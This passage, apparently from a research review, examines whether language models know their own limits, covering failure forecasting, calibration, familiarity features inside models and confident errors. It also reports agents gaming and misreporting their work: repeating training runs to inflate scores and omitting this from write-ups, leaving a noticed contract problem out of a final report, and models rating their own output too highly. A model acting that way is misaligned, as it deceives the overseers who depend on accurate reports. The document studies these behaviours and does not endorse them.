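But Fukui also questioned the agents privately during the task and kept their answers separate from their work. In one run with Claude Opus 4.7, an agent's private answer compared several sections of the contract and noted that its terms all favoured the same party, although the contract looked balanced. The final report mentioned none of the four contradictions and treated the work as sound. Fukui compares this to *anosodiaphoria* rather than anosognosia. Patients with anosodiaphoria acknowledge an impairment but are indifferent to it.

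The private answers are weaker evidence than this comparison suggests. A contract can favour one party throughout without contradicting itself, and the passages Fukui quotes do not mention the conflict between Singapore and Tokyo. The agent had recorded a serious problem with the contract, but it may not have recorded the problems the report was supposed to find. The private answers were also separate from the material that went into the report, so the observation may not have been passed on to other agents, rather than being disregarded.

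How often this happens is unknown. Fukui chose the transcripts as examples. Fukui also tried to measure the behaviour with an automated judge, but only 17% to 50% of its flags were correct, depending on the prompt. Searching for reassuring phrases did not work either, because words such as "resolved" also appeared in legitimate contexts.

As with the ignored nose, the information was present but did not normally affect the report. The private questions may have drawn it out, just as asking people about their nose makes them notice it. A missing image under a strict output format is a clearer example, since OpenAI's looser instructions were enough to make GPT-5.2 decline more often.

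Overlooking the nose, however, is harmless because the other eye makes up for it. A fault in a contract is new information that the client needs, and in Fukui's experiment no other agent made up for its omission. Fukui did not test whether asking for every concern before combining the agents' work would have put the problem in the report.

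## Tests of whether AI models can forecast their own failures

To test whether a model can forecast its own failures, researchers ask how likely it is to succeed at a task, have it attempt the task, and compare the forecast with the result. The attempt is necessary because a missing ability shows only when the model tries the task, whereas an experimenter who leaves out an image knows what is missing before the model answers. The forecast is a self-report, but it involves introspection only if it draws on the model's internal state. A model could instead base it on how hard the task looks or on what people have written about similar models, which an outsider could also do.

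### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model completes four of ten tasks. If it forecasts an 80% chance of success for every task, it overestimates its success rate by 40 percentage points, and its forecasts don't show which tasks will fail (AUROC 0.5). If it instead forecasts 90% for the four tasks it completes and 70% for the six it fails, its average forecast is 78%. It is almost as overconfident, but its forecasts perfectly separate the successes from the failures (AUROC 1).

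Rescaling can repair the second set of forecasts. Anyone who has seen enough results can apply

corrected forecast = 5 × stated forecast − 350 percentage points

which turns 90% into 100% and 70% into 0%. The best correction for the first set is to replace every 80% with 40%. That removes the overconfidence, but a user still doesn't know which tasks to check.

Many studies also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower scores are better. The correction lowers the first set of forecasts' score from 0.40 to 0.24 and the second's from about 0.30 to 0. A score of 0.24 is a useful baseline because a forecaster who knows only the success rate p and states it every time scores p(1 − p), here 0.4 × 0.6.

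### Forecasts before the attempt

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues introduced a measure called P(IK), the "probability that I know", and showed that language models can predict which questions they will answer correctly. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) extends it to P(IS), the "probability that I succeed", for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools.

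Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, first tested models on 1,140 single-step Python programming problems. Models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of solving each problem and attempted it in a separate run. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning, because a model could have used it to solve the problem before giving its forecast.

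Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at predicting which problems they would solve. More capable models were not generally better at this. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell and AUROC rose with capability, although most of them still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

In a second experiment, each model received nine work contracts in a row. Each contract paid $1 if the model solved a programming problem and cost it $1 if it failed. For each contract, the model gave a forecast and accepted or declined, and everything that had happened so far stayed in its input. The researchers chose the problems so that the model could solve half of them.

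A contract with a probability p of success has an expected profit of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1 dollars, so accepting it is worthwhile only when p is above 0.5. The models' decisions roughly fitted their own forecasts, with some extra caution about losses. The problem was that the forecasts were too high. Even after a run of contracts in which they had failed half the time, all the models still forecast a success rate above 50% on average.

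Some of this persistence is reasonable, because eight results are weak evidence. Four successes and four failures are only twice as likely with a true success rate of 50% as with one of 70%. But they are about 60 times as likely at 50% as at 90%, so a model that starts out very confident should become much less confident.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted most contracts at first but only about half from the fifth onwards, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost nothing. Sonnet's AUROC did not improve, so it had not become better at telling which problems it could solve. Instead, it had become more cautious, which raised its profits because it could already tell these problems apart to some extent. For example, a model that accepts every contract and succeeds at half of them makes nothing on average, but one that accepts half of the contracts and succeeds at 60%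 of those makes 10 cents per contract offered (0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4)).

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested how well models forecast their own success on terminal tasks, in which an agent types commands to configure a computer, process data or repair software. It compared GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with downloadable weights, with Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, which are small enough to run on a consumer device. On the easier of two benchmarks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, Tmax-9B by 22 and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On the harder one, the overestimates were 15, 24 and 41 points. All three models lowered their forecasts for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell.

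GLM-5.2 also had the best Brier score on the easier benchmark, 0.21, compared with 0.30 to 0.40 for the small models. It completed 72.8% of those tasks on a single attempt, so forecasting 72.8% for every task would have given it a score of about 0.20 (0.728 × 0.272). The same calculation gives about 0.25 for Tmax-9B and 0.24 for Qwen3.5-9B. All three models would therefore have scored better by forecasting their own success rate for every task, although this would require knowing the rate in advance.

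The researchers ran each task 32 times per model, so individual forecasts can be checked. On a task that involved logging in to a server, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On another task, the forecasts did reflect the difference between the models. Qwen3.5-9B forecast 18% and succeeded once, while GLM-5.2 forecast 96% and succeeded 29 times. Suvarna and colleagues picked these two tasks as illustrations, so they do not show how often either pattern occurs. On the login task, the same forecast was about right for one model and badly wrong for the other, which we would expect if both models had simply judged how hard the task looked.

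People are often poor at these forecasts too. Barkan and colleagues cite a study of trivia questions and hand-drawn pictures in which language models were about as good as humans, or better, at predicting which items they would get right.

### Forecasts during and after the attempt

A model should predict its success more accurately once it has started work. Barkan and colleagues tested this with 499 software repairs. The model could make up to 70 tool calls per repair and gave a new forecast after each one.

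All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked through the task. Their AUROC, a measure of how well their confidence separated successes from failures, rose early and then fell below its starting value, because their confidence rose quickly on repairs they would complete and slowly on those they would not. Only four of the ten models tested, all from OpenAI, separated successes from failures significantly better after finishing than after the first step. Models that reasoned at length before answering did no better than the rest.

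Kaddour and colleagues used 100 harder repairs, which changed four files on average. One agent wrote each repair, and a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance that it was correct. The second agent made its estimate either before the work began, seeing only the task and the existing code, or after reading the finished repair. In a third version, it was instructed to look for bugs before estimating.

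| Model | Repairs that worked | Average forecast after reading the repair | AUROC before the work | AUROC after reading the repair | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Gemini's forecasts were even higher before the work, 99% on average, which left almost no room to rank one task above another.

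With only 100 tasks, the AUROC values are rough. For GPT-5.2-Codex after reading the repair, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.70, so its forecasts may have been no better than chance. The difference between columns is just as uncertain for each model alone, but all three models did worse after reading the repair than before it existed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the agent first forecast a 45% chance of success because it could not look up an exact setting that the repair needed. After reading a neat repair, the reviewing agent forecast 82%, but the repair failed.

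Other agents gave forecasts while the work was going on. The average for Claude Opus 4.5 was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% at halfway and 17% at three quarters. Its true success rate was 27%, so its average forecast was probably about right at some point between the last two checks. But its AUROC was only 0.52 at both of those checks, where 0.5 is chance. Its confidence fell on both successful and failed repairs, and slightly more on the successful ones.

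Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered every model's forecasts. GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts fell by 11 points for repairs that worked and 12 points for those that failed, so the model became more pessimistic but no better at telling them apart. Rescaling the ordinary forecasts brought their average close to the actual success rate and reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, far more than the search for bugs did. But this kind of rescaling keeps the forecasts in the same order, so their AUROC stayed at 0.58 and they still gave hardly any information about which repairs to trust.

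Searching for bugs lowered Gemini's confidence by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude's by 16 and 8, though either difference could be due to chance. In one failure, the ordinary reviewer had 85% confidence in a one-line change. The reviewer that looked for bugs had 25%, correctly objecting that a later part of the program would still leave out the new information.

The reviewing agent did not write the repair, so it could read the result, as any other programmer could, but had no access to what happened inside the model during the work. These forecasts therefore test how well a model can assess work by another copy of itself, and a good score would not have been evidence of introspection.

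### Does a model know more about itself than an outsider does?

Suvarna and colleagues had each model pick the attempt most likely to have succeeded from 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B. On the easier benchmark, a random choice would have been right 42% of the time and a perfect judge 85% of the time, since some tasks had no successful attempt. Qwen3.5-9B was right 54.2% of the time, while GLM-5.2 was right 64.6% of the time when judging Qwen3.5-9B's attempts. Stronger models are generally better judges, so Qwen3.5-9B may still have had inside information about its own attempts, but not enough to make up for GLM-5.2's greater ability.

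A fairer test compares a model's predictions about itself with those of an outsider that has the same information and similar ability. Felix Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict how they would respond to hypothetical prompts. A model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. This suggests that the first model used something not in the records, although the advantage held only for simple tasks.

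Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald (2025) found no such advantage when they asked 21 open models which sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a nearly identical model. The two results are compatible, because Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves and Song and colleagues did not. Self-knowledge about hypothetical behaviour may also have little to do with self-knowledge about grammar.

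In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) avoids asking models about themselves because their training data contains so much human introspection that they can easily imitate it. He adapted his tests from research on animals, which cannot describe their uncertainty but can skip a question that seems too hard.

In the Delegate Game, a model sees a difficult question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate. The aim is for the team to get as many questions right as possible. The model has already seen how the teammate did on similar questions. Before the game, Ackerman tested the model alone and recorded which questions it could answer. A model with some access to its own confidence should pass questions it got wrong in that test to the teammate more often than questions it got right.

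It could also do so because a question looks hard to anyone. Ackerman therefore controlled for outward signs of difficulty, such as the subject, the question's length and, where possible, the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. The remaining correlation was statistically significant for many of the models but never exceeded 0.3 for any of the 17 models on any of the four question sets. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for about 9% of the variation.

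Whether a model answered correctly is a crude measure of its confidence, because a model can be confident in a wrong answer. For some models, Ackerman could use the probabilities they had assigned to the answer options in the earlier test. A model that spreads its probability over several options is less certain than one that puts nearly all of it on a single option. This uncertainty was a better predictor of delegation than correctness was, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model. These probabilities are not part of a model's input as it writes, so the result suggests that its decisions depend on some earlier internal signal, which researchers can look for in the activations.

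The models often relied as much or more on outward signs of difficulty, and nearly 30% of the signs that predicted delegation pointed the wrong way. For instance, several models delegated more of the questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. OpenAI's models were also reluctant to delegate, and some models rarely did so even when the teammate had been right every time. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 ever helped its team do better than either member would have done alone, by 5.4 points on one question set and 8.6 on another.

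Ackerman's second test, the Second Chance Game, asks whether a model can predict the answer it would give. It shows the model a question from the earlier test, tells it that its previous answer was wrong, and asks for a different one. The previous answer itself is hidden, so the model can avoid repeating it only by working out what it must have been. Because models sometimes change their answers for no clear reason, Ackerman also ran a version that told them their answer had been "lost in transmission". The score is

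(change rate in the game − change rate in the neutral version) / (1 − change rate in the neutral version)

A model that changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 60% in the game scores 0.5, which is about what the best models scored. A model could raise its score by answering at random, but the models that changed more often still did better than random guessing on questions they had previously got wrong. When they changed an answer, most of them usually switched to their original second choice. Three OpenAI models passed all of Ackerman's checks on both sets of multiple-choice questions.

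Ackerman's results are therefore evidence of a readout that is detectable but too weak to rely on. They are also a reason for caution in comparing models with people. A person who could work out their earlier answer would find it easiest to avoid repeating that answer when they had been sure of it, but the models changed their answers more often when they had been unsure. This suggests that the models were probably not silently repeating the first test.

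### Judging one's own work

An outside judge also avoids self-preference, the tendency to rate one's own work too highly. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own repairs a 23-point higher chance of success than those by other models. Gemini 3 Pro instead rated GPT's repairs 19 points above its own. Both were overconfident about repairs from every model, so Kaddour and colleagues conclude that self-preference can't explain the overconfidence.

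Greater ability does not seem to stop models from favouring their own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more advanced models were no less biased than the others and in some cases were more biased.

Using several models as judges helps only if they make different mistakes, just as a second eye can see what falls in the first eye's blind spot only if its own blind spot is elsewhere. When Kaddour and colleagues asked for forecasts before the work began, all three models predicted the same outcome, success or failure, for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct. After the search for bugs, they agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of those predictions were correct.

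### Training on past failures

A model can also learn about its limits from a record of its failures. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in three text-based environments: household chores, adventure games and online shopping. At each step, the agent chose an action and stated how likely it was to complete the whole task. When the attempt was over, training rewarded every forecast c according to the outcome Y, which was 1 for success and 0 for failure:

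reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

This is 1 minus the Brier score for a single forecast. If the true chance of success is p, the average reward is

1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on the forecast, so the agent maximizes its expected reward by stating exactly p.

In one version, the agent trained on recordings of attempts by the untrained model. The AUROC of its forecasts rose from 0.52 to 0.68 on household chores, from 0.58 to 0.72 on the games and from 0.46 to 0.85 on shopping. A simple predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output, ignoring its stated confidence, scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80 respectively. Because this predictor outperformed the trained agent in two of the three environments, the agent's gains may not reflect greater self-knowledge.

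The step number is so informative because successful attempts end early. When the agent did household chores live, about 20% of its attempts succeeded, but those attempts contained only 5.7% of all the steps, so on average they were about a quarter as long as failed ones. Someone who knows nothing about the agent can therefore guess that an attempt is going badly if it has reached step 30.

Hathidara addressed this by examining the first three steps, where a baseline that uses only the step number does no better than chance. In a second version of the training, the agent learned from its own live attempts at household chores. Its AUROC over the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the reward. A control agent, rewarded only for completing tasks and stating its confidence in the right format, reached 0.71. So some of the improvement was real, and it appeared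 from the first step. In one check before training, the agent had stated a confidence of exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks.

To find out what the agent had learned, Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, so the agent could not rely on the task's difficulty to predict failure. On household chores, the agent had learned which tasks it tends to fail, but training did not clearly improve its ability to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In the adventure games, this ability improved over the first three steps, but the improvement disappeared over the full length of the attempts.

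Calibration improved much more than discrimination. Across all steps of the household chores, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, mostly because the agent became less confident, with its average forecast dropping from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Forecasting 5.7% at every step would give a calibration error near zero and a Brier score of about 0.054 (0.057 × 0.943). The trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054, so the best beat this constant forecast only slightly and the worst did not beat it.

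Among the 10% of early steps where the agent was most confident, 56% to 66% belonged to attempts that succeeded, up from 49% before training. A user could benefit from this modest improvement by letting the agent continue in those cases and checking the rest. But a second model trained on the agent's record of successes and failures might have learned the same thing. Binder and colleagues trained a second model in this way, but Hathidara did not, so this experiment can't show whether the agent used anything beyond that record.

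### How failures can hide behind a good average

Calibration and AUROC both summarize a model's forecasts across a whole set of tasks, so a model can score well on both and still give no warning about one kind of task that it always fails.

Suppose a model attempts 1,000 tasks. It forecasts 94% for 850 of them and completes 800, which is 94%. It forecasts 0% for the other 150 and completes none. Its calibration is almost perfect. For the AUROC, compare each success with each of the 200 failures. The success has the higher forecast in the 150 cases where the model expected to fail and ties in the other 50, so the AUROC is

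(150 + 0.5 × 50) / 200 = 0.875

For comparison, the highest AUROC in the table of software repairs above is 0.64. But the 50 unexpected failures could all involve converting times between time zones. The model would then fail every such task after forecasting a 94% chance of success, and the overall figures would not show it. Rescaling the forecasts would not help, because these tasks have the same forecast as the 800 successes.

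The pattern is obvious once testers sort the results by whether a task involves time zones, but it is hard to think of that category. Perimetry doesn't have this problem because the visual field has only two dimensions, so a machine can test a grid of places and be fairly sure of finding any large scotoma. Tasks can't be laid out on a grid in this way. Testers have to choose the categories, and they may miss a weakness that is spread across several categories or limited to a small part of one.

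If time-zone tasks are rare, the model's failures on them also have little effect on training that rewards accurate forecasts. In the example, changing all 50 forecasts from 94% to 0% would improve the Brier score from about 0.047 to 0.003. With only one such task in 1,000, the improvement would be less than 0.001.

A forecast for a whole task also doesn't show which part will go wrong. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their response length limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. The failures were visible in the data, and GPT-6 Astra reported them, but as a key finding about the models' abilities rather than as the result of its own mistake. In the terms used earlier, there was a trace and a readout, but the report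 misidentified the cause.

A model may also recognise a failure and not report it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tried to invent a better way to train AI models. When they made little progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. The transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. Epoch's researchers discovered the repeats by checking the work, but could not tell how much of this was due to deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

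## Signals of missing knowledge inside language models

Ackerman's delegation experiments suggested that some models' choices depend on an internal signal that is present before they answer. Studies of activations have identified a signal of this kind. A name the model doesn't recognise can produce activity that familiar names do not. This is the clearest difference between language models and the optical blind spot, because nothing from the optic disc marks part of the scene as missing.

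### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied Google's Gemma 2 models with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a model's activations into simpler parts. It approximates the activations x at one point in the model as

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ + b

Each d is a fixed pattern called a *feature*, each a is that feature's strength for the current input, and b is a constant. Training keeps most strengths at zero, so only a few features are active at a time. Researchers can often tell what a feature responds to by looking at the text that activates it.

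The researchers tested the models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model gave at least two correct facts about it, and as unknown if every fact was wrong. They compared how often each feature was active for known and unknown names. Some features were active almost exclusively for one group, and the best ones separated known from unknown names in all four categories. One was active for "Michael Joordan" and the film "20 Angry Men", which do not exist, but not for Michael Jordan or "12 Angry Men".

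This feature works like the entry "Anna: not coming" on Dennett's guest list, because its activity is a positive sign that something is missing. It can exist because the model receives the name, even if it lacks facts about that name.

The signal might only reflect how odd a name looks, which an outsider could judge equally well. Brzezinka (2026) tested this in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, using 1,200 real Polish names and 240 invented ones. Probes trained on activations from before the answer separated real names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93 in the largest model from each of four families. Classifiers given only the spelling reached at most 0.79.

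Brzezinka also measured the correlation between the signal and the number of people who looked up each name on Polish Wikipedia. It rose from 0.19 to 0.36 after developers trained Llama-3.1-8B further on Polish text. The names were the same, so the signal must partly reflect the model's own training. A self-report based on the signal could therefore count as introspection.

### How a familiar name switches off refusal

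Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how features affect one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They gave it an unfinished sentence about the sport that Michael Batkin plays, without the usual chat format, and it continued with "Pickleball". Training on text prediction rewards plausible guesses. When they asked about Batkin's sport in a chat, the model apologised and wrote that it could find no definitive record of him.

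The refusal came about roughly as follows:

1. The chat format activated a group of "can't answer" features. It seems to do this whatever the question is, so refusal is the default.
2. The name "Michael Batkin" activated "unfamiliar name" features, which strengthened the "can't answer" features.
3. The question activated features related to sport, which made the names of sports more likely as answers.
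4. Nothing about Batkin activated the "known answer" features, which would have suppressed the "can't answer" features. The push towards an apology therefore outweighed the push towards a sport.

"Michael Jordan" does activate the "known answer" features. They suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

The model refuses to answer unless a signal of familiarity prevents it, so it does not need a separate detector for each thing it cannot recall. The visual system has the opposite default, and a person sees the page as complete unless a signal contradicts this.

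To test this account, Lindsey and colleagues changed the features directly. When they strengthened the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened those features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified". Ferrando and colleagues got similar results with Gemma 2 2B. Strengthening its "unfamiliar name" feature made it refuse almost every question, even one about a famous basketball player. When they changed the model's weights so that it could no longer produce this feature, it refused much less often.

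Brzezinka repeated the experiment on a newer model, Gemma-4-12B, with questions about Polish athletes. Pushing the activations towards "unfamiliar" raised the refusal rate for famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing them towards "familiar" lowered the rate for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model fluently made up biographies. Random changes of the same size garbled the text and never produced a refusal.

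These interventions were much stronger than the natural signals. Strengthening the "unfamiliar name" features did not make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan, so Lindsey and colleagues think they found only part of the mechanism. The experiments show that familiarity can control refusal, but not how many ordinary refusals it explains.

The signal had less effect on direct self-reports. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew each name, and it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Strengthening the familiarity features changed this only slightly.

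### A familiar name without the facts

A language model can recognise a person's name without being able to answer a question about them. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model then produced a plausible title from his field. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features strongly enough, it refused to answer. It also refused, without any intervention, to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers, whose name did not activate the "known answer" features.

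*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured familiarity and accuracy separately in four Polish models. Even in the smallest, probes separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, although the model lacked reliable facts about most of the 42 famous athletes tested. According to a strict judge, it answered correctly in all five attempts for none of the athletes, while the largest model did so for 19. A more lenient judge put the numbers at 6 and 33.

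The familiarity signal therefore affects the answer but misidentifies what the model doesn't know in these cases. A better signal would depend on the particular fact. Ferrando and colleagues found a candidate feature in an older Gemma model. It separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73, but it also responded to text about undisclosed or unexplained things. Brzezinka's attempts to separate right from wrong answers about famous athletes gave inconsistent results.

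### Signals that do not lead to a refusal

A model can also have a strong internal signal of unfamiliarity and answer anyway. In 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of them obscure or invented, Brzezinka's four Polish models refused twice and hedged once. In the later study, the largest models from three families never refused in 1,600 answers each. Only Gemma-4-12B refused, on 52% to 64% of questions about real people but 3% of those about cities. Its refusals evidently depend on the type of question as well as on familiarity.

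Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the point at which such signals get lost. They gave ten open models questions with no definitive answer, questions about passages that did not contain the answer, and multi-step questions with a necessary document removed. Just before each model began to write, they compared its score for the likeliest first word of an answer with its score for the likeliest first word of an abstention, such as "I don't know":

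Δ = z(answer) − z(abstention)

The model usually answers if Δ is positive. In one example Δ was 3.25, which made the answering word about 26 times as likely as the abstaining one (e^3.25 ≈ 26).

Δ separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the activations must have contained information about the difference. But Δ still favoured an answer for 27% of the unanswerable questions. The parts of the model that promoted answering tended to act early, while those that promoted abstention acted later and often too weakly to reverse the effect.

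Multiplying the output of the abstention parts by as much as 1,000 hardly reduced the unsupported answers, so the weakness of that output was not the whole problem. A small classifier that read the activity of both groups of parts made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the model did. The model was therefore losing useful information when it combined the two groups' outputs into its first word.

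A careful human reader could also recognise many of these questions as unanswerable, so the experiment is better evidence about how models lose a signal than about whether they have privileged knowledge of themselves.

### Why training might favour a guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models guess because developers optimise them for tests that give no credit for admitting uncertainty. Suppose a test has 100 questions and gives one point for each correct answer. A model that answers 60 correctly and leaves the rest blank scores 60. If it guesses on the other 40 and gets four right, it scores 64. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one gives partial credit.

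They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a mistake would cost t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being correct then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.5, each mistake costs a point, and the guessing model's score falls from 64 to 28.

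This argument could explain why a model's uncertainty doesn't show in its answers, but its strength depends on the type of question. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that guessing on a multiple-choice test raises the expected score even for a model that knows nothing, while guessing on an open question raises it only if the model has some useful information. Also, changing how a benchmark is scored directly affects training only if developers train on that benchmark.

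Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested a related idea, that training rewards models for answers that merely look well sourced. Across 900 questions about law, science and medicine, asking for citations sharply increased the number of invented ones in models with post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, but not in the three original models without it. The two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points.

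But Naboulsi also predicted that post-training would increase invention most where the temptation was greatest, and it did not. The models may simply have been following the instruction to provide citations. Naboulsi concludes that reward is possibly the cause but that this is unproven, and that proving it would require changing the reward during training.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) changed the reward, though not for citations. Moderate rewards for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. Training can therefore strengthen the readout, although this does not prove that existing tests weakened it. Developers already train some models to abstain, as Haiku's default refusal shows.

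### Confident errors that repeat

Incentives matter less if nothing in the model marks an answer as doubtful. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for errors that models make with high certainty. They selected questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly, added an introduction, such as a child asking for help with a school project, and recorded when the answer became wrong. In between 10% and 40% of these errors, the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

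For one Llama model, the confident errors under two different introductions overlapped by 27%, compared with about 4% for random sets of errors of the same size, so the errors were not just noise. However, one of the introductions told the model that guessing was better than not answering, which may have encouraged errors.

These errors still differ from the blind spot, because the model had the correct information and could produce it when asked plainly. *HACK* (2025) classifies errors by whether the model has the information and how certain it is. The errors most like the blind spot are those the model makes with high certainty when it lacks the information. Simhi and colleagues deliberately left out cases in which the model consistently gives a wrong answer as if it were true.

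Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied repeated errors without separating them by what the model knows. They sampled 15 answers to each question, with some randomness, and called an error *self-consistent* if all 15 had the same meaning as the model's main answer. As models got larger, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, but self-consistent errors did not.

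A common way to detect errors is to measure how much the samples disagree:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of samples with meaning i. If nine of 15 samples give one answer and six give another, H is about 0.97 bits. If all 15 agree, H is 0 whether they are right or wrong. The table gives the AUROC of this and other methods across four models and two question sets.

| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
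|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability the model assigned to its answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same set of questions | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe trained on the other set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

The first method fails partly because the researchers selected errors on which the model's answers agree. Its AUROC can fall below 0.5 because some correct answers vary more than these errors do. The other rows are more informative. Asking the model about its own answer works less well for self-consistent errors, and so do the probes, which were small neural networks. But the probes stay well above chance, so many of these errors seem to leave a trace inside the model. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) also reports that probes detect errors that a model's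 stated confidence misses.

A probe can detect a model's errors better from another model's activations than from the model's own. Tan and colleagues had the larger Qwen2.5-72B read answers from Qwen2.5-7B and trained a probe on the larger model's activations. For self-consistent errors on science questions, this probe scored 0.87, compared with 0.83 for a probe on the smaller model. The best combination of the two probes gave no weight to the smaller model's activations.

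Self-consistent errors resemble the blind spot because repetition does not reveal them. A person who keeps staring at the paper still sees white, and a model that answers a question 15 times gives the same wrong answer each time.

### What a failed probe can prove

If a probe does no better than chance, the trace may still exist in a form that the probe cannot detect. Suppose two activations, x₁ and x₂, can each be 0 or 1, and a gap is present exactly when they differ. A linear probe with score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b would have to give positive scores to (1, 0) and (0, 1) and negative scores to (0, 0) and (1, 1). But both pairs of scores add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, which can't be both positive and negative, so no linear probe can work. A rule that checks whether the two activations differ would find the gap every time.

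The trace may also be in another part of the model, or the probe may have learned from the wrong examples. Naboulsi cites work by Wen and colleagues in which a probe trained to detect deliberately misleading answers did not work on answers that misled people unintentionally. Naboulsi therefore decided in advance that a probe performing near chance would not count as evidence that the models had no internal signal.

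An internal signal can strongly affect a model's behaviour even if it predicts that behaviour poorly. Brzezinka's familiarity score hardly predicted which obscure and invented athletes Gemma-4-12B would refuse to describe (AUROC about 0.6), yet pushing the activations towards "familiar" eliminated those refusals.

If all of a model's training texts about a fact make the same mistake, nothing inside the model can show that it is a mistake. Suppose every text gives 1847 as the year a bridge opened, but it opened in 1849. If 1847 had been correct and the texts had been the same, training with the same random choices would have produced the same model, so no probe of its activations could reveal the error. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues more generally that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether what it recalls is true.

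We don't know how many self-consistent errors arise this way. Tan and colleagues suggest that widespread misconceptions in training data may be one cause. But Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. If most of these errors came from false statements both models learned, we would expect more overlap, though the larger model may also have learned corrections that the smaller one missed. Real training data often contain such corrections. For example, an 1848 newspaper that describes the bridge as unfinished would conflict with the date, and that conflict could leave a trace in the model.

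## Experiments that alter a model and ask whether it notices

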